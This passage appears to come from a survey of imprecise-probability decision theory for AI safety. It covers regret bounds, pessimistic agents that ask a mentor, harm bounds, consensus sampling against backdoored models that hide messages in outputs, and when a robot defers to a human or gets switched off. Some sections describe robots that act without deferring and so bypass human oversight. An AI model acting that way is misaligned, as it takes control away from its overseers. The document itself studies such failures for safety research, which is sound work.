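In the example, b is 0.5 for the copy environment and 0.25 for the reverse one, because the agent would have said "tails" after tails. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in the copy environment and 0.25 in the reverse one, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The agent says "tails", as it had planned.

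The square brackets contain the expected reward of the entire plan under p, so the agent makes the same comparison after seeing the evidence as before. The update rule therefore implements resolute choice. With White's painted coin, an agent that follows it keeps its bet after looking. The factor p(E) also reduces the influence of members that predicted the evidence badly. If p gave the evidence a probability of 0.01, the difference between two actions under p is multiplied by 0.01.

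Kosoy credits the rule to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who expressed it in terms of preferences between actions, and considers the combination with learning theory to be the new contribution. An agent with a single distribution can ignore b, since adding the same number to every action's value does not change their ranking. With a set of distributions, b differs from member to member and can determine which one is worst. The agent's choice then depends on what it would have earned if things had gone differently, as well as on its beliefs about the present. Anyone who agrees with Elga that people with the same evidence and goals should have the same options will see this as a defect.

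### How fast such agents can learn

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes an outcome and a reward. Ordinary theory assumes each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024), a master's thesis, instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes. In every round, the environment can choose any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

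One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema are unknown constants. But the split between beach and cinema trips can change with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The agent tries to learn the two constants and choose settings that keep waiting times low whatever the split.

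Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses compatible with the outcomes so far. It picks the one that guarantees the highest reward and plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome allows it to narrow the list. It is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the environment does within a hypothesis. The agent either earns the reward it expected or gets evidence that helps it narrow the list.

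The expected regret after N rounds is at most a constant times √N, up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. The constant grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. Regret grows only with the logarithm of N if, whenever mistaking one hypothesis for another would lead to a worse arm, the two hypotheses predict average outcomes for that arm that are at least some fixed distance apart.

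These results require each credal set to consist of all distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too abruptly with it. The restriction to equations excludes many natural hypotheses, such as that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy shows that the restriction can't simply be dropped, because for one family of hypotheses that come close to being inequalities, regret can grow at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), where D is the number of dimensions. With 21 dimensions this is N^0.9, which is so close to proportional to N that the agent hardly learns.

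Appel and Kosoy's later framework allows any closed convex sets. They define a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while it cannot yet tell the hypotheses apart. They prove that no algorithm can learn the class of hypotheses if this coefficient shrinks too slowly as the agent's estimates improve. If it shrinks fast enough and the agent has a good enough estimation method, their algorithm learns the class.

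The estimates come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions lie outside its credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than that total, so the bettor for a true hypothesis can't keep winning, which limits the market's total error against that hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, the sum of the errors over all rounds is at most about 12 with 99 percent probability, on a scale where the largest possible error in one round is 1.

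Another bettor makes money whenever the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm needs this bettor because a prediction can lie inside the true credal set and still be too high. For example, if a hypothesis only sets a lower bound of 0.7 on an arm's reward and the actual reward is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but could lead the agent to choose badly.

Appel and Kosoy apply the framework to bandits like those in Kosoy's thesis, reducing the dependence on dimension from quadratic to linear. They also apply it to *robust Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states and each action leads to a credal set of next states and rewards. Their proof for these processes uses inequalities as hypotheses, so inequalities do not always prevent fast learning. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most H√(S³AT), up to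 constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. The new bound assumes that the reward in an episode is at most about 1, and it is informative only when T exceeds H²S³A, which is 500,000 episodes for ten steps, ten states and five actions.

### Does assuming the worst make every action look bad?

Critics object that an agent that prepares for the worst has no reason to choose one action over another, because something terrible could follow from any of them. For example, it might have a stroke in the next few seconds whatever it does, so all its options look equally bad.

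Kosoy replies that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it does not know and cannot learn.

The formula for the value of a plan supports her. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.05 to a hypothesis under which anything can happen, so that every action has a lowest reward of 0. Under the remaining 0.95, one action earns 0.6 and another earns 0.5. Their values are 0.57 and 0.475, so the agent chooses the first action, as it would have without the hypothesis. A hypothesis that makes all actions equally bad has no effect on the choice. If some action offers protection, such as a shelter that guarantees 0.1 in the disaster, the hypothesis adds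 only 0.005 to that action's value. The effect is small because the theory keeps rewards within a fixed range. If the loss from a disaster could be a thousand times as large as the gain from an ordinary success, a probability of 0.05 would be enough to decide most choices.

The reply also relies on precise weights for the hypotheses, which someone who favours suspension of judgement may find as arbitrary as any other single prior. The regret bounds partly avoid this problem, because they hold for every hypothesis in the class, however plausible the agent thinks it is. But they only cover problems in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. In a bandit problem, the true hypothesis guarantees the same reward in every round, whatever the agent did before, and a robust decision process restarts with each episode. An agent whose first mistake could be fatal would need something else, such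 as someone it can ask for help.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives another example, in which assuming the worst can protect an agent from a stronger opponent. Omega, who is good at predicting both people and facts, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions. The answers to the two questions are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob can bet on the answer to the chosen question, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong, or he can refuse. If Bob has a single distribution and believes that his bet does not affect the answer, he always bets, because he must give either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can pick a question he will get wrong, so Bob loses $0.475 per round on average. An agent whose credal set includes every way Omega might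 choose the question refuses to bet and loses nothing.

Answering by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict would do even better. The answer would be right half the time whichever question comes up, which is worth 0.05 dollars per round under every distribution in the set. But Appel and Kosoy treat random number generators as part of the environment, so the agent can't assume its coin is private. Whether it should refuse then depends on how well Omega can predict the toss.

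### From theorems to working systems

The regret bounds show how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation, which Kosoy's thesis does not address. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for decision processes is not efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret proportional to √T. Their betting market is computable when there are finitely many hypotheses and observations, but it must track a separate bettor for each hypothesis.

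Planning is easier if the agent already knows the credal sets. According to Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an algorithm can compute the best plan for a decision process with a fixed number of steps. The series also describes how to simplify an ordinary decision process by merging states. For example, a traffic model could treat all busy junctions as one state, whose probability of clearing within a minute lies between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on details the model leaves out. A good plan for the simplified process then comes with a performance guarantee for the full one.

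None of these works describes a trained system that uses the theory. Qiu and Luedtke's networks resemble such a system in that they are trained for the worst prior in a set. But their designer fixes that set in advance, and the networks do not learn which of several sets is correct.

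## Whether deferring to the set is a safe default

An agent whose first mistake could be fatal cannot learn by making mistakes. It might instead defer to its credal set, acting only when the set's members agree. How cautious this is depends on how the agent defers, because some ways of deferring permit actions that others forbid.

### Four ways to defer

Suppose a control system runs a chemical reactor and the pressure reading suddenly jumps. The system has two models, one in which the pressure sensor is faulty and one in which the reaction is overheating. The table gives the expected value of three actions under each model.

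| Action | Sensor faulty | Reaction overheating | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the sensor | 10 | −40 | −40 |
| Shut down the reactor | −8 | −10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | −5 | −30 | −30 |

Let us say that a member of the set *recommends* the action with the highest expected value under that member, and *approves* of any action that is better under it than doing nothing. The system could then follow any of these policies:

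- Do anything that some member recommends. The system may restart the sensor or shut down the reactor.
- Act only if every member approves. Restarting the sensor is worse than doing nothing if the reaction is overheating, and shutting down is worse than doing nothing if the sensor is faulty. The system therefore does nothing.
- Maximise the worst case. The system shuts down the reactor.
- Hand over to a human when the members recommend different actions. The system calls the operator.

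E-admissibility permits any action that some member of the set recommends, while Γ-maximin selects the action with the best worst case. E-admissibility lets the system restart the sensor, which is the worst of the three actions if the reaction is overheating. A system that needs every member's approval is not allowed to restart it.

Enlarging the set also has opposite effects on these two policies. An extra member can only increase the number of actions that at least one member recommends, and can only reduce the number that every member approves of. A designer who widens the set to be careful therefore makes a system that needs unanimous approval more passive, but makes one that needs only a single recommendation less restrained, until it may do almost anything.

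Requiring unanimous approval protects the reactor only if doing nothing is harmless, and here doing nothing may lead to a loss of 30. Calling the operator has the same weakness, because the system does nothing until the operator answers.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that plans for the worst case and can ask for help. It has a prior over environments (world-models) and updates it in the usual way. At each step it takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward over those models.

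Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08. A new procedure is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under these models, and the usual procedure is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. If β is 0.85, the agent keeps only the first two models and chooses the new procedure, which is worth at least 0.8 under both. If β is 0.95, it keeps all three and chooses the usual procedure.

An agent this cautious would hardly explore, so it can ask a mentor, such as a human expert, to choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to their posterior probabilities. It asks if the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the example with β = 0.95, the worst-case value is 0.5. If the agent draws the first world-model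 and a mentor who would use the new procedure, the mentor would earn 0.9, so the agent asks if the random amount is below 0.4. That happens 20 percent of the time if the amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety result is that, for any event E of limited complexity that has never happened before, a high enough β makes it very probable that the agent will never be the first to cause E. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

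The proof uses a world-model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so evidence cannot lower the probability of this doomsday model relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always considers the doomsday model. Any plan that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

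How high β must be depends on the prior. Let w be the prior probability of the true environment, and let c be the probability of the doomsday model divided by that of the true one. The probability that the agent causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this below 5 percent requires a β of at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that w could rise considerably if the mentor chose the actions for a long period. If it rose to 0.9, a β of 0.999955 would be enough. But this experience cannot raise c, because the two models agree about everything that has happened so far.

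The agent is just as reluctant to cause a good event, such as curing a disease, before the mentor has done so. But it can do better than imitate the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 1/2. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The guarantee requires the true environment to be among the world-models, which Kosoy considers implausible for any class that is feasible to learn. Cohen and Hutter can use a class so broad that this assumption is harmless, but then nobody can compute the posterior. Their results on performance and on asking also don't indicate how long the agent will need its mentor.

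### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses similar mathematics to estimate how dangerous a proposed action could be. The method starts with a prior over theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action. Nobody knows which theory is true, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives.

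Let i* be the true theory. With the same probability, the true chance of harm is at most

the maximum over theories i of P(i | data) × P(harm | i) / (δ × P(i*)).

This bound can be very loose. If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the denominator is 0.0005. Even if an action has only a 0.0001 chance of causing harm under a leading theory with a posterior probability of 0.9, the bound is at least 0.18.

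Another result in the paper uses a set of theories instead of weights, discarding improbable theories according to a threshold α. If α is less than δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. As long as it does, the true chance of harm is never more than the upper probability of harm across the remaining theories. A system that acts only when this upper probability is low therefore acts only when harm is improbable under every remaining theory.

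Suppose the system keeps every theory with a posterior probability of at least 0.0004. A theory with a posterior probability of 0.001 that gives the action a 0.5 chance of causing harm is enough to block it. If further evidence lowers that theory's posterior probability to 0.0001, the system discards the theory, and the upper probability of harm may fall to 0.0001, the probability that the leading theory assigns.

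So the set must be wide enough to keep the true theory but narrow enough to permit useful actions. The designer has to choose α without knowing the prior probability of the true theory. If that probability is 0.001, the threshold of 0.0004 is too high for the guarantee to hold at δ = 0.05. If no theory in the prior is true, the proof does not apply.

### Consensus sampling

Models that generate text or images raise a different problem, because an output can be harmful in ways that no inspection would reveal. For example, code may contain a hidden vulnerability, and an ordinary-looking picture may encode a secret message. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes returning an output only if several models could plausibly have produced it.

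Their algorithm needs to sample from k models and compute the probability that each gives any output. The user chooses how many of the models, s, to assume are safe, without having to know which ones, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. To get the probability of accepting that output, it averages the s smallest probabilities that the models give the output and divides by the average of all k probabilities. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

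Here is an example with three possible outputs, three models and s = 2.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm never returns c, although the third model produces it 80 percent of the time. Each round succeeds with probability 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. All three rounds fail with probability 0.45³, so the algorithm abstains about 9 percent of the time.

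Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of returning a given output is exactly the average of its s smallest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average over any particular s models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times as large. If two of the three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing something unsafe, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model's outputs are always unsafe.

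However, the algorithm may abstain too often to be useful. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the bound on abstention is 0.9 to the power R. Bringing that bound below 1 percent takes 44 rounds, and the bound on risk is then 44 times the risk of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, especially in long answers. Agreement is much easier for yes-or-no decisions or short factual answers.

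In their main demonstration, an image model answered 30 prompts such as "a horse running through a meadow". Two of the three sources produced ordinary images, while the third hid a 20-digit number in each image. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent to zero as R rose from 1 to 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12 percent. The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues say. The dishonest source gave a probability of 1 to its own image, and the two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

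*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often and that members who behave strategically weaken it. The paper's variant never abstains, because it returns one of the rejected outputs when every round fails. In the example above, with three rounds, it would return c at least 5 percent of the time. More rounds would make this rarer, but the risk in the original example was zero only because the sampler could return nothing.

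### When the members share a fault

Now suppose all three models have the third one's distribution, so each gives the harmful output c a probability of 0.8. The average of the two smallest probabilities equals the average of all three, and the algorithm accepts whatever it draws. It returns c 80 percent of the time and never abstains. Kalai and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but it only bounds the risk at 2.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

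Consensus sampling can make even a partly shared fault more likely. Suppose that in the original example b is harmful instead of c. A user who picked a model at random would get b a third of the time. Consensus sampling with three rounds returns b 41 percent of the time, because it removes c and most of the probability goes to a and b.

Kalai and colleagues expect their method to help more against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in several models. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, and some jailbreaks work on many models at once. Adapters of a single pretrained model can also share faults.

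Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often unanimous answers are wrong in a system that answers medical exam questions. The system draws eight answers from one language model. If they differ, it looks up evidence and asks again, until all eight agree or it has run eight rounds. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the eight answers agreed in the first round on 59 percent of the questions in the MedQA benchmark. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 were wrong. On a much harder benchmark, 79 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

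Wang and colleagues compared several scores for telling right answers from wrong ones. They report each score's *AUROC*, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the score ranks the right answer higher. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. On MedQA, agreement in the final round had an AUROC of 0.512, while a score based on how the agreement came about had an AUROC of 0.696.

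This comparison understates how well agreement predicts whether an answer is right. The system stops when all eight answers match, so final agreement is the same for the 646 unanimous answers that were right and the 100 that were wrong. Agreement in the first round, before the system had brought the answers closer together, scored 0.677, so the history of the later rounds added little on average.

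For those cases, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence against the unanimous answer and showed it to the model. Across three benchmarks, wrong answers changed 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the time and right answers only 3.3 to 5.5 percent. Irrelevant documents had almost no effect on MedQA, so the content of the evidence mattered. But roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change. A score combining this test with a check on whether the model's eight explanations supported each other reached 0.685 on the unanimous MedQA answers.

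They then used questions with known answers to set a threshold for abstaining, with a target error rate of at most 15 percent. The system answered 55.3 percent of the unanimous questions and got 9.0 percent of those wrong. At these rates, it would answer about 413 of all 746 questions, 37 of them wrongly. It would pass the other 333 to a clinician, of which it would have got 63 wrong and 270 right. The method avoids most of the shared errors, but it withholds about four correct answers for each error it avoids.

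Eight samples from one model are more likely to share errors than eight separately developed models, so these error rates do not apply to every credal set. Wang and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice questions and models of about 8 billion parameters. They cite broader evidence from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, that the leading models of that time almost never abstained when they should have and that training for reasoning made this worse. Newer models may do better, but a designer would need to test this before letting the model decide whether to abstain.

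### Why a robot would wait for permission

A system that hands over a decision also needs a reason to leave it with the human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this in an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but must learn it from the human's choices. The robot has a plan and can carry it out, do nothing, or defer. If it defers, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

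Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the human if it suits her and −8 if it does not, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot thinks the plan suits her with probability q, so acting has an expected value of 18q − 8. If the human always decides correctly, deferring is worth 10q, which is never less than the value of acting or doing nothing. But if she makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 9.6q − 1.6, and the robot should defer only if q is between about 0.17 and 0.76. If q is 0.95, acting is worth 9.1 and deferring is worth 7.5, so the robot acts without deferring to her.

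Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the human is more likely to err when the options are close in value. If she never errs, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she sometimes errs, a robot with no uncertainty about her utility never defers, while an uncertain robot may or may not. If asking her has any downside, a robot with no uncertainty does not defer even if she never errs.

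They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that used a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that used approximate posteriors sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference.

The robots in these results have one distribution over the human's possible utilities, so they don't need a credal set to be uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues, replying to the criticism that an AI system should use sets of probabilities, argue that a system can use precise probabilities to learn about a person whose own beliefs or preferences are imprecise. But a set can change the decision. If q could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, the lowest expected value is 4.16 for deferring and 2.8 for acting, so a robot using Γ-maximin defers. E-admissibility permits either option, because acting is better when q is 0.9. A robot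 that may choose any option that is best under some member of the set could therefore still bypass the human.

### Forced choices

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which people must say which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues object that some options are *incomparable*, meaning that each serves one of a person's aims better and neither is better overall. Someone who has to choose between them anyway may not choose the same one every time.

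Suppose a shop manager cares about cost and customer satisfaction. Inspecting a returned product before paying scores 8 for cost and 2 for satisfaction, while refunding immediately scores 2 and 7. If she weights cost by w and satisfaction by 1 − w, she prefers the inspection when w is above about 0.45. If w varies between 0.4 and 0.6, she will sometimes choose the refund and sometimes the inspection, but she will never choose an option that is worse than another on both cost and satisfaction.

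A robot that assumes the manager has a single, fixed utility function will interpret these reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain of her average weights, it will conclude that it can apply them more reliably than she can, so it will not defer. But the manager has done nothing irrational. She was undecided and had no way to express it, so the robot mistook her indecision for error.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people answer that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never *dominated*, meaning that neither acting nor doing nothing is clearly better than deferring.

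This result is weaker than it may seem, because an option that nothing dominates is permissible, not required, and acting immediately may be permissible too. If the robot proposes the inspection and the refund happens otherwise, acting is better for cost and worse for satisfaction. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot takes no action when it is undecided, so their robot stays under supervision partly because of this default. A designer has to supply the default in addition to the several utility functions.

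### Waiting and asking for help

Whether abstaining or handing over is safe depends on what happens in the meantime. Benavoli and colleagues point out that switching off an aeroplane's autopilot is safe because a qualified pilot is there to take over. Without a pilot, the designer has to provide another way to reach a safe state. The reactor's system could shut the reactor down first and then call the operator. This limits the loss to 10 under either model, whereas calling first and doing nothing while waiting could lose 30.

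Deferring also requires enough help to handle the questions the system refers. At the error target in the medical study, the system would refer about 45 percent of the questions on which its answers all agreed, and many of those on which they differed. A hospital with few clinicians could not answer them all. A looser threshold would refer fewer questions but let more errors through.

The person who helps may also share the system's mistake. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who saw wrong suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, even though they had been trained to use AI. So if a system sends its tentative answer along with the question, the opinion it gets back may be less independent. Wang and colleagues propose also sending clinicians the evidence against the answer, but have not tested whether this helps.

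Cohen and Hutter's mentor avoids this problem by choosing the action instead of judging the agent's proposal. They warn that someone who only watches may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if that person would never start it. But the mentor must still be available and know enough to act safely in situations the agent finds unfamiliar.

Whether deferring works well enough therefore depends on the decisions involved. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when a person should let an AI system decide, assuming that both have precise probabilities. She would be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she trusted the system's expectations completely, meaning that if she learned it expected some quantity to be at least t, she would expect at least t as well. If the system's values may also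 differ from hers, she would need them to match hers almost perfectly.

A person can have good reason to let a system make one kind of decision for her without agreeing with its probabilities. Suppose the system gives rain a probability of 0.6 on some days and 0.4 on others, and she thinks that it always rains on the first kind of day and never on the second. Because she doesn't know which kind of day it is, she should let the system decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, whatever the price. But if she learned that the system had given a probability of 0.6, she would want to buy at a price of 0.9, and the system would not.

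Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable system may face different decisions from those a person would have faced. For instance, a system that can negotiate automatically might enter high-stakes negotiations that no human would have started. Its record on earlier decisions may then be a poor guide to how it will perform. The error limit in the medical study likewise holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, so a hospital that began using the system for rarer diseases would have to test it again.
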